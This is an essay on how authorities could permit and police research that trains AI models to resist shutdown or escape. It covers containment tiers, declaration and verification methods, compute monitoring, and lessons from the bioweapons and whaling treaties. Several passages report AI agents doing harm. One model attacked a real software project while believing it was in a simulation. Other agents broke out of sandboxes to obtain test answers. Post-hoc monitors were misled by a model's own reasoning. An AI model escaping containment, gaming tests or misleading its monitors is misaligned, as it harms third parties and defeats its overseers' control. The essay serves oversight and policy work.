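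In AISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a stranger's software project. This was not a containment failure, since AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, and that it ended the tests once it detected the activity. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI's later investigation found the model continued such attacks even when told that the target was a real person with no part in the test.

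### Why Case B would be harder to contain

Nobody had trained any of these models to escape. Anthropic reports that in the first three incidents Claude did not copy itself out or deliberately try to leave its test environment. The OpenAI agents did break out, but they did so to find test answers, and the losses OpenAI lists are credentials and private data, not weights. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is crude because the connection was not open in every run, but it suggests that serious misconduct was rare and that laboratories saw it because they run so many tests. The developer in Case B would run a similar number of tests on a model that tries to escape every time.

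The remedies that worked best afterwards mostly make a model less likely to try to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when its models ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. The developer in Case B cannot use that remedy, because it wants to study a model that tries hard to escape.

The model in Case B would also have an unusual reason to treat real systems as legitimate targets. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. The Case B model would have made 125,000 attempts in networks that were actually simulated, and been rewarded for breaking out of them. Its training would not have taught it to stop if it reached a real network.

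Monitoring becomes harder for the same reason. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. They missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the monitor concluded from the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. In Case B, an alarm for escape attempts would sound in every run, so the developer needs an alarm based on where traffic goes, one that treats any signal at the edge of the facility as an emergency whatever the model wrote about it.

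Difficult tasks add to the problem. The OpenAI agents were working on a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. For a model, a simulated network with excellent defences is another task it cannot solve, and the real network around it may be easier to get through. The developer should therefore worry more about the security of the real network when the defences under test are stronger.

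If a model tries to escape at nine in ten of its 125,000 opportunities, keeping the chance of any escape below 1 per cent requires a success rate of no more than about one in 11 million attempts. Demonstrating this with 95 per cent confidence would take some 34 million attempts without an escape, about 270 times the number of opportunities in the project. Testing can find flaws in the containment but cannot establish safety at that level, so the developer would have to rely on there being no outside connection at all.

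Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment that avoids this difficulty. Anthropic trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real training environments in which models could cheat, then tested it in scenarios resembling the summer's incidents. The model showed a propensity to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Another language model wrote the replies to every command, so no command ran on a real machine. This is a good way to study the tendency of a powerful model, but it cannot show whether a particular set of defences would hold, which is what the developer in Case B wants to know.

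### Containment in three tiers

The following tiers are a proposal. The first tier fits projects that start by notice under the model clause. The middle tier fits the smaller comparison suggested for Case B, which would train Qwen3.6-27B to replicate.

| Measure | Weak model, such as Case A | Model that sometimes replicates, such as Qwen3.6-27B | Frontier model trained to escape, as in Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
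| Capability ceiling | Fails all 60 replication attempts | Training pauses for a new test at levels set in advance | The same, with outside reviewers present |
| Hardware | One machine, disconnected and checked before each run | Dedicated machines behind two independent barriers | Separate facility with no outside link |
| RAND security level for weights | 2 | 3 | At least 4 |
| Tools and credentials | Pretend targets | Copies of real software, no working credentials | The same, with supplies entering by one inspected route |
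| Staffing | An investigator and a colleague who can stop the run | Someone on call whenever the model runs | Two people on site, independent of the research team |
| Power | A plug within reach | A switch that no connected computer controls | Automatic cut-off unless staff renew it |
| Incident reports | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours, plus weekly review of logs | Within 24 hours, plus daily review of logs |
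| Disposal | Delete at expiry | Delete at expiry | Delete when the approved tests end |

The capability ceiling comes first because it determines how much risk the other measures must contain. It works only if researchers retest the model's capabilities as it changes. In the top tier, the starting model is already too capable for any ceiling to keep the risk low, and the pauses let researchers catch a sudden improvement before it continues overnight.

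Hardware should count as isolated only if nothing the model can reach can itself reach the outside. OpenAI's sandboxes met only a weaker standard, which was to have no direct outside connection of their own. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a plan to run high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, with technical measures that prevent the code from altering its own boundaries. That is a reasonable standard for the middle tier. Case A is harder to judge if the researchers rent a chip from a cloud company, because a rented machine's isolation depends on someone choosing the right setting, and a wrong setting caused the Anthropic and Meta incidents. But requiring owned hardware would exclude many university groups, and the model in Case A is weak, so checking the setting before every run seems enough.

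Protection against theft deals with people as well as models. RAND, a research organisation, defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), according to the attackers that a system can probably stop:

- level 1, amateurs;
- level 2, professionals making opportunistic attacks;
- level 3, criminal syndicates and insiders;
- level 4, the routine operations of the most capable state-level attackers;
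- level 5, those attackers' highest-priority operations.

Level 2 on RAND's scale is adequate for Case A, whose weights are worth almost nothing to a thief. Case B needs at least level 4, because a state might well want a model that is good at spreading through networks. These levels are minimums because the scale measures resistance to human attackers, and a model trained to escape is an additional attacker that starts inside the system.

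Some practical steps are simple. Anthropic reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to systems holding weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A developer can also limit how fast data leaves. At 10 kilobytes a second, copying a frontier model's weights would take more than three years if they filled a terabyte, and copying the 28 gigabytes of the model in Case A would take about a month. But a speed limit does not stop small files from being copied quickly. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a tiny add-on to one layer of a 14-billion-parameter model was enough to misalign it. Anyone who has the public model and the add-on has the misaligned model.

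Tools and credentials determine what an escape attempt can achieve. The model needs something to attack, but it does not need credentials that work outside the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to keep the keys for its service outside that environment, to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that each task has a solution. It also asks them to have the model under test try to escape first, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The developer in Case B should do this with its ordinary frontier model before training a model to escape. It may find enough weaknesses to make the more dangerous experiment unnecessary for some time.

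At OpenAI, staffing failed before the technology did: someone had seen the warning, but the people making decisions did not understand it. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A small project can adopt this rule at no cost. At Anthropic, human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. In the top tier, therefore, the people who can stop the run should not be the people waiting for its results. In a related letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how the company authorises weaker safeguards during tests. An exempt project should be able to say who authorised them and when.

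An outside means of cutting power matters more here than in other AI work, because a shutdown-resistant model has practised defeating software stop commands. The switch should cut the electricity supply, and no computer the model can reach should control it. In the top tier, the power should go off automatically unless someone renews permission every few hours. OpenAI is building something similar in software, to end tests when the people it alerts do not respond. Cutting the power would probably still work against today's models. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* summarises an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator, of agents inside four AI companies. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small unauthorised deployments but could not make them highly robust against active efforts to shut them down. But cutting the power cannot stop a copy that has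 already left the facility, and it may destroy evidence unless the logs are stored elsewhere.

The duty to report incidents within 24 hours is useful only if someone is looking for them. Anthropic took seven months to find its January incident. It identified the other three within a day of starting to search, and notified the affected organisations three days later. Early reports should also stick to what happened. Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, based partly on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Six weeks later, the company said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

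Outside investigators need to be free to choose what they examine. OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excluded the warnings in May and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster on 19 July. Three people spent six days at the company for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic's later agreement with METR runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and includes transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. For an exempt project, the authority should set the scope of the investigation.

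### Publication ends containment

Researchers who publish an organism's weights give up every measure in the table, since they can no longer count the copies, cut their power or delete them. Turner and colleagues were still sensible to release their emergent-misalignment organisms, because those models gave bad advice but did not try to escape. The release let other groups check the results and run their own tests on identical models, as groups later did with Szablewski and colleagues' organisms.

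The same release also shows how little a partial safeguard achieves. Turner and colleagues compressed their data to keep it from automated tools, but one reader warned that a company's software would probably open an ordinary archive. They then added a password and printed it in the project's instructions. The password keeps the data away from automated tools, as intended, but anyone who reads the instructions can open the files.

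Whether to withhold the weights or the recipe depends on which is expensive to reproduce. The model in Case A is so cheap to rebuild that withholding the weights while publishing the training data protects nothing. The authority therefore has to decide on both together, and should usually allow publication of both for a model that only resists a pretend switch. In Case B, the computation alone would cost about $200,000 at $3 per chip-hour, and a copyist would also need a frontier model to start from. Anyone who obtained the weights would need neither. The weights should never leave the site, and neither should the records of successful attempts, which another developer could use as training examples. Outsiders can still check the work by sending in a detection tool for the site's staff to run, or by coming to run it themselves.

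### Deleting the model instead of reusing it

When a project ends, its researchers may want to train the bad trait away and keep the model for other work. Recent evidence suggests that they could not be sure this had worked. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two OpenAI models on insecure code, which made them misbehave broadly. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests, but they still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as a request to format the answer as code.

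Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. In one experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and they did not study resistance to shutdown. Harmless training does sometimes erase a learned behaviour, as De la Fuente and Conmy found with a desirable one. But ordinary testing cannot show whether a behaviour has been erased or left dormant, since it may appear only in response to a cue that no tester has tried. For an evasive model, the likely cues are a shutdown notice, a terminal or an unfamiliar network, and a reused model would encounter all of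 them in everyday work as an agent.

Deleting the model does little harm by comparison. The researchers in Case A can keep the data, settings and test records, and quickly rebuild a near-identical model if someone disputes their findings. They should delete the final weights, the intermediate versions saved during training, the backups and any add-on files. The developer in Case B has more to lose, and will be tempted to keep its model for the next round of tests. Each extra month is another chance for someone to steal the model or for it to escape, so the developer should have to justify keeping it again at each renewal. A model involved in an incident should be kept, because investigators will need it. Whoever holds it should quarantine the weights, as OpenAI did, and set a date for deciding whether to destroy them.

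## Declaring the work and checking the declaration

Under the model clause, the authority receives a notice for a small project and an application for a larger one, but the clause doesn't specify what either must contain. A useful declaration would have nine entries, some of which an inspector can confirm much better than others. The table fills them in for Case A, using the earlier plan of five resistant models and five controls. The hashes it mentions are short codes computed from a file, which change if anyone alters the file.

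| Entry | What Case A would declare | How an inspector can check it | What the check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Name, version and hash of a public 14-billion-parameter model | Compare the trained weights with the public ones | Training on a stronger model's answers |
| Training objective | Interfering with a pretend off switch | Compare each trained model with its base | The researchers' motives |
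| Data | 10 million tokens per run, with a hash of each dataset | Re-run parts of the training | The behaviour the data produces |
| Computation | 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP per run, for ten runs on one chip | Recalculate it and compare with the logs | Runs on another machine |
| Site | One room and one disconnected machine | Visit without warning | Changes between visits |
| Staff | The investigator and a colleague | Interview them and read the access logs | Helpers whom nobody named |
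| Planned tests | 60 replication attempts per model, plus shutdown tests | Repeat them on the same weights | Abilities the tests do not draw out |
| Publication | The paper and data, and the weights if permitted | Search for what has appeared | Private sharing |
| Deletion date | Within two years of the notice | Watch staff delete every listed copy | Unlisted copies |

For the technical entries, drafters can start from *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), which lists claims a developer can sign about a training run. The claims cover the data and how the developer sampled it, the version of the code, the settings, the type of chip, and the start and end times. The developer attaches the signed claims to a hash of the finished model, so nobody can reuse them for another model. A signature shows who made a claim and that nobody has changed it since, but the claim may still be false.

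Researchers can't complete all of this in advance, because their plans change from run to run. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would partly solve this problem for the training runs it monitors. The authority approves a set of small changes beforehand, and the laboratory reports each one when it makes it. An exempt project could similarly declare its limits at the start and add a short signed entry before every run.

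### What an inspector can confirm

The base model, which largely determines what the finished model can do, is one of the easier entries in the declaration to confirm. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads a small sample of a model's weights and compares it with samples from well-known base models. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this takes about two minutes and needs no specialised chip. In a test on 15 public models, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates and reported no false matches. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) also uses weights alone, in this case to distinguish a model's fine-tuned descendants from models trained to imitate it.

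Such tools cannot detect distillation, which is training on another model's outputs, and Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim that theirs would catch someone determined to evade it. The researchers in Case A could declare a weak public model, then train it on a frontier agent's records of breaking into computers. The trained model's weights would still match those of the declared parent. The replication test is a better safeguard in this case because it measures the model's ability directly.

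Confirming that the researchers ran the training they declared takes more work. Two honest runs from different random starting points usually end with different weights, so repeating a whole run and comparing the results proves little. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check short stretches instead. The researcher posts a full specification of the run, saves the model's state at regular intervals, and records a hash of the saved states in a log that nobody can alter undetected. The verifier learns which stretches to check only after the hash is logged, through a random draw. The verifier then restarts the training at the beginning of each chosen stretch and checks whether it ends close to the state the researcher recorded.

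If a share *s* of the stretches is fabricated, checking *k* of them has a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *s*)^*k* of exposing the fraud. When a tenth are false, 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Reading the logs can't replace these checks. Nguyen and colleagues also tried detecting fabricated runs from training statistics, but when a forger replayed statistics from a genuine run, none of their detectors could identify the forgery. However, their largest network had 500,000 parameters, and the model in Case A is 28,000 times as large.

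*SciCheck* also lets scientists experiment freely before they post a specification, without recording those runs. An exemption cannot allow this, because an exploratory run can produce a resistant model as easily as a final one. Every run needs an entry, even if the authority checks only a few.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar spot-checks to language models, for customers who pay a cloud company to fine-tune a model they may not see. The re-run takes place in a protected part of one of the company's processors, a few layers and a few training steps at a time. The customer learns whether the company used the agreed base model, data and settings, but never sees the weights. With evasive models, the re-run should always happen at the declared site, because the saved states may be evasive models too, and an inspector who took them away would breach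 containment.

Inspectors can partly check the training objective by comparing the model before and after fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested this on 33 model organisms, built on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers gave both versions of each model the same unrelated web text and measured the average difference in their internal activity over the first five tokens. When they added this difference to the fine-tuned model's activity, it wrote text resembling its fine-tuning data. An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the broad aim of the training as agents that could only question the models. An inspector using this method might discover that a model declared as resisting a pretend switch had learned to break into networks.

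Finding an undeclared subject this way would be strong evidence, but a search that found nothing would do little to show that there was none, because mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. Careful researchers have a good reason to mix in ordinary text, since the traces make a model organism less realistic. The method also reveals the subject of the training but not the goals the model acquired. Verifying in practice which goals a developer trained a model to follow remains an open problem, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a report on secure devices that would record what AI chips do.

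Inspectors also have to test the trained models because, as Ye and colleagues found, reading training data may not reveal the behaviour it produces. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three difficulties with testing someone else's model: making sure it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and having tests that work. In Case A, the inspector can check that it is the right model by comparing the hash of the weights under test with the last entry in the training record, and can keep the process secure by testing on the researchers' own machine. The third difficulty remains, because a model may have abilities that no test draws out.

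### What compute monitoring can find

All these checks assume that someone has declared the work. To find undeclared work, an authority might try watching the chips. Each run in Case A uses 8.4 × 10^17 FLOP, about one 12,000th of the 10^22 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring. They calculate that 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, could reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, or about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate a run in Case A takes 53 seconds, and all ten runs take about nine minutes. (The rate is roughly two and a half times the one behind the earlier figure of 35 minutes on one chip, because it assumes less precise arithmetic. One chip would need about 14 minutes.)

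In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers a project effectively undetectable if it uses fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Each run in Case A uses less than a thousandth of that total. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares three tasks: keeping known chips under control, stopping people from acquiring more, and finding hidden ones. As the computation needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden chips becomes unworkable first.

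Compute monitoring therefore cannot find undeclared work like Case A. Lowering the threshold would not help, because one low enough to catch Case A would apply to anyone who used a single H100 for 15 minutes.

Case B, at 10^23 FLOP, is ten times the monitoring threshold and exactly at the separate ceiling that Scher and colleagues' treaty text sets for further training of an existing model. Because further training has its own ceiling, the computation used to train the original model does not count against either case. The text also lets the authority make exceptions for safety evaluations, even for runs above the ordinary limits.

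At the same rate, a thousand chips would finish Case B in about 28 hours. Sixteen H100s would take 73 days if they had enough memory, but they probably don't. Together they have about 1.3 terabytes, and fully training a frontier model takes several times the space of its weights. So anyone doing this in secret would need a larger cluster. Scher and colleagues expect authorities could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

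The developer in Case B doesn't need a secret site because it already has a large data centre that the authority knows about. Scher and Thiergart describe how inspectors could account for the chips at such a site: the operator keeps a register of its jobs, the inspectors verify it, and the operator shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. But a thousand chips working for three days use less than one ten-thousandth of the yearly capacity of a site with 100,000 chips, and such accounting is unlikely to be that precise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) limits its proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The authority could use monitoring to make the developer say what its chips were doing, but if the developer described escape training as ordinary reinforcement learning, the authority would need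 other evidence to find out.

Most people obey the law, and researchers with careers to protect have more reason than most to do so. This weakens the objection that only honest researchers, who least need watching, would file declarations. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. The effect on evasion training could be weaker, because one person can do a small project alone in an afternoon. A duty to declare would also make it easier for colleagues to report violations, since even a junior researcher who cannot judge whether an experiment is too dangerous can usually find out whether anyone declared it.

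### Checks on people and records

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying restrictions on AI research. He is concerned with research that makes AI more capable, and many of the mechanisms are for finding secret projects or monitoring chips. Seven of them suit declared work on evasive models:

- Pre-registration requires researchers to file their plans before they start. Its weakness is that the later effects of research are hard to predict.
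- In AI-assisted code review, an AI model screens an organisation's code, experiment logs and documents, and tells inspectors only about possible violations. Inspectors must make sure that the review happens every time, and that nobody has tricked the reviewing model and it is not sabotaging the review.
- Resident auditors work full-time inside an organisation, as government inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher expects organisations to find them harder to accept than record-keeping.
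- Signed attestations come from several employees, perhaps five or more from different divisions, who periodically state that no restricted research is under way. They are cheap, but would not stop a highly competent violator.
- Record-keeping obliges an organisation to keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and to hand them over on request. It provides weaker evidence than an auditor on the spot.
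- Pre-publication review lets the authority see results before anyone else does. Computer scientists often share code publicly while they are still writing it, and would have to stop doing so.
- Whistleblower programmes offer secure channels, protection and sometimes money. Scher's model is the US securities regulator's programme, which pays 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of such programmes unclear, because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

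Several of these measures make no sense for Case A. Its two researchers cannot supply five signatures, and any whistleblower would have to be one of them. One chip running for a few hours does not justify an on-site auditor. Pre-registration, record-keeping and a review before publication would take the researchers perhaps a few days over the whole project, and would give the authority most of the information it could use.

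Case B justifies all seven, though two need adapting. A code reviewer that looked for prohibited research would raise an alarm at almost every file, because the project's purpose is escape training. It should instead compare the code with the declaration and report differences. Staff can attest that the declaration includes all evasion training, rather than that none is under way, and the signatories should include people from the security team who gain nothing from the results. Scher cites a US law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify company accounts, with criminal penalties for false statements. Whistleblowers need protection from their contracts as well as from their managers, and Scher and colleagues' treaty text would void any non-disclosure agreement that claims to limit a protected report.

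### Whether pre-registration removes excuses

Scher argues mainly that pre-registration prevents accidental violations, but he adds that it may also reduce plausible deniability. If every researcher has to file a plan, prohibited work can happen only when the authority misjudged the plan or the researcher avoided the process, which is itself a flagrant violation. In either case, the researcher cannot plausibly claim not to have known that the work needed permission.

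This works well when the plan is specific. Suppose the researchers in Case A declare that their study uses a pretend switch, and an inspector later finds a model trained to disable the real shutdown controls of a cloud service. Without the declaration, they could say that this had always been part of their safety study, but now they would have to explain why they left it out.

If researchers file a vague plan, such as a notice to "study how persistence arises in agents", almost anything they do will fit it. The model clause makes this worse because it lets a small project start if the authority does not object within 14 days. The researchers could then argue that the government knew about their work and allowed it. The exemption should therefore protect only what the declaration describes, and the authority should be able to reject a notice for vagueness alone.

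Scher's two possibilities also leave out surprises. Researchers might declare an experiment honestly, and the authority might judge it correctly on what was known at the time, but the trained model might still turn out to replicate itself. The authority would then need to know when the researchers found out and what they did next. The plan cannot show either, but dated test results can if the researchers record each result before starting the next run. The model clause already requires them to stop and report within 24 hours.

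Pre-registration does nothing about the coding agent in Case C, because its maker cannot file a plan for behaviour it does not know about.

### What inspectors may see and what thieves could learn

Inspectors need to see a lot, but they can do so without removing anything. Scher and colleagues' treaty text would give the authority's staff supervised access to all the code and data for a monitored run, with a log of who looked at what, and would bar them from taking data or storage devices off the site. These rules would suit an exempt project. The text would also let the authority ask for copies of the model during and after training, which would not suit one. In Case B, this would put an escape-trained model in a second building that thieves could attack, so the authority should test the model where it is.

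Companies will worry about their trade secrets too, especially if inspectors might later work for a competitor. Technical methods can reduce what inspectors have to see. Jin and colleagues' method could let an inspector check a run without seeing the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to work out which model another came from using only the probabilities that each assigns to chosen texts. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would therefore limit verification to large-scale computing, but an exemption for evasion training cannot be limited this way because even the smallest projects have to file a notice.

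The declarations may be the greater danger. A complete set would show where every evasive model is, how capable it is, who can reach it, what protects it and when its owners will delete it. Chemical plants also declare their stocks, but a thief has to carry the chemicals away, whereas someone who gets into the right computer can copy a model from another country. This hardly matters for Case A, because the model is cheap to rebuild. The entry for Case B would be valuable to a hostile state even without technical detail, because the staff names would show whom to bribe or deceive.

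The authority should therefore divide the information by how much harm it could do:

- The public could see the organisation's name, the investigator, the general aim, and whether the project needed approval. This is enough for other scientists to notice if results never appear.
- The authority would hold the base model, the computation, the test scores, the hashes and the list of staff. It should keep the location and security arrangements of sites like Case B's on a system with no outside connection, and the law should exempt them from public-records requests.
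- The weights, the training recipe and the records of successful escapes would stay at the site, where inspectors could examine them.

For Case A, the authority could publish almost the whole declaration immediately. For Case B, it could publish more after the developer has deleted the model, though not the recipe.

If a model leaks anyway, the authority will want to recognise it. A hash of its weights will no longer match if the thief changes even one of them. Fingerprints like those Bin Adil and Aamir use are designed to survive ordinary fine-tuning. Each takes up about 1.5 megabytes, far too little to rebuild a model from, so the authority could safely keep one for every model it approves.

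## Recognising prohibited work done under the exemption

A developer can fill in every entry of a declaration truthfully and still abuse the exemption. Even a project that nobody abuses can make evasion easier. An authority has to deal with three different problems:

- *False purpose.* The developer wants an evasive model as a weapon or a product, and calls the work research to get permission.
- *Diversion.* The researchers want an answer to their question, but someone later uses the weights, the data or the results for a prohibited end. That person may be a thief, a manager or one of the researchers.
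- *By-product.* The research is honest and nobody misuses it, but it advances evasion anyway. A team might train each new model to beat its latest detector, for example, and after ten rounds have a model that beats most detectors.

Case B, in which a developer trains a frontier model to escape, could involve any of these problems. The training run would look the same whichever it was, with the same base model, simulated network and rewards, and the same 10^23 FLOP. The weights depend on what the developer rewarded, whatever its reason for doing so. An inspector could re-run parts of the training, confirm that the declaration was accurate, and still not know which problem, if any, the project had. Most of the evidence is outside the run, in how the developer chose the run's scale, what tests accompanied it and where its products went.

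Lawyers and scientists have argued over the same difficulty under two older treaties, one on biological weapons and one on whaling.

### Biological weapons and protective work

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans biological agents except in types and amounts that a country can justify for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A country may therefore keep a deadly microbe to develop a vaccine. Unlike the chemical treaty, the convention sets no limit in grams or tonnes. It also has no provisions on research, as Enemark notes in *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, and no measures for verifying compliance, as Rosenberg notes in *Allergic Reaction*. A British draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both, according to Leitenberg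 (2014) in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*.

The Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme worked through the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and through Biopreparat, a new, nominally civilian organisation. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime production and together could have started making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

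The Soviet biological weapons programme was revealed by a defector, not an inspector, when the director of one of its main laboratories fled to Britain in October 1989. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. President Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that September to open its military biological sites, but the negotiations over access failed in 1996. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified to Congress in 2014. Outsiders got into the Biopreparat and agricultural sites because American and European programmes were paying to convert them to civilian work.

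The Soviet government disguised a national weapons programme as peaceful research. A better definition of peaceful research would have done little to prevent this, because the government never had to justify a particular experiment to anyone outside. The treaty provided no way to expose the programme, but a defector exposed it, which is a strong reason to protect whistleblowers under an AI exemption.

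The later disputes over American biodefence are closer to Case B, because the government said openly that it was studying weapons in order to defend against them. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed three secret projects, which Brugger (2001) describes in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*:

- In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet for spreading bacteria, because it feared that the original was for sale. Intelligence officials said the model had no fuse.
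- In Project Bacchus, the Defense Department built a small production plant from commercial parts, to see how easily others could do so and whether such a plant could be detected. It produced only harmless bacteria.
- In Project Jefferson, the department planned to recreate a modified strain of anthrax reported in Russia, to test the American vaccine against it.

The government said that all three projects, Clear Vision, Bacchus and Jefferson, were defensive and that lawyers had reviewed them. A former general counsel of the US arms control agency called the government's reading of the treaty a "gross misrepresentation". Enemark compared each project with the treaty's wording and found that Clear Vision was the most likely to have breached it. The treaty bans delivery devices "designed" for hostile use, and design does not depend on what the owner intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still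 designed to fire bullets. Enemark considered the legality of Bacchus questionable at best. He thought Jefferson had the strongest case because it responded to a known threat and officials had limited it to a gram or less, but he still had doubts about it.

A ban on models "designed to evade shutdown" would cover every model organism of shutdown resistance, however good the researchers' reasons for building it, so they would depend entirely on the exemption.

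Jefferson also illustrates the by-product problem. Russian scientists published their work on the vaccine-resistant strain in a journal in 1997, and a few years later the United States was planning to make the strain for its own defence. A European official told Brugger that the American projects would make it easier for other countries to pass off their work as biodefence.

Outside observers can also judge the same activity innocent or guilty depending on who does it. In 2005 the US State Department accused China of keeping parts of an offensive biological weapons programme, and warned that its military scientists had published studies of how bacteria survive in aerosols. A year earlier, an official at a planned American biodefence centre had summarised its tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse", words that Enemark points out would also describe an offensive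 programme.

### Killing whales for science

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has a wider exemption, and a court has ruled on its abuse. Article VIII lets a member government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", in whatever numbers and on whatever conditions it thinks fit. The International Whaling Commission's scientific committee comments on proposals but cannot veto them.

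In 1982 the commission adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. It took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic the next season. Whalers killed more than 6,700 minke whales over the programme's 18 years. In 2005 Japan replaced it with JARPA II, which roughly doubled the annual target for minke whales and added two larger species. Japan said it needed the whales to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how the species competed for food. Australia sued in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice described JARPA II's results, which were far from what Japan had planned.

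| Species | Target per season | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06, 505 in 2006–07, 551 in 2007–08, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13; about 3,600 in total |
| Fin | 50, after two trial years at 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | 50, after two trial years at none | None |

Australia argued that the programme was commercial whaling in disguise. The court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". It did not need to decide whether Japanese officials were sincere. Officials could have other motives, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed. The court left the scientific merit of those aims to scientists, and expected Japan to explain its choices because Japan had issued the permits.

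The court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research and that some of the data required dead whales. But by twelve votes to four it ruled that the permits were not "for purposes of" research, for several reasons taken together:

- Japan had not studied whether it could kill fewer whales by making more use of other methods.
- The research plan barely explained the figure of 850. Japan calculated the minke sample over six years and the others over twelve, and a shorter period generally requires more whales. It gave inconsistent reasons for the six years, which its own expert called "arbitrary".
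- The samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to give the information Japan wanted, by its own calculations.
- Japan kept the same aims and targets for years although it was catching almost none of the larger whales that it said it needed.
- The programme had produced two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine minke whales and did not address its stated aims.

The court also considered Japan's explanations for the low catches, which were a fire aboard its main ship and sabotage by protesters. It found it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but noted that catches had already fallen to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan cited. Selling the meat did not by itself make the programme unlawful, because the treaty allows it. But the court noted that the head of Japan's fisheries agency had told legislators the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke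 whale meat".

The court held by thirteen votes to three that Japan had complied with the rules on submitting its plan for the whaling programme JARPA II for review. An AI authority that checked only whether declarations were complete would approve a programme like JARPA II.

### What Japan did next

The court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more for that programme. The Institute of Cetacean Research, which ran the programmes, lists none in the Antarctic for the 2014–15 season. The following season Japan began a new programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60 per cent below the old target. This time the whalers met the target exactly, killing 333 in one season, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Japan Killed 112 Pregnant Whales in the Name of Scientific Research*.

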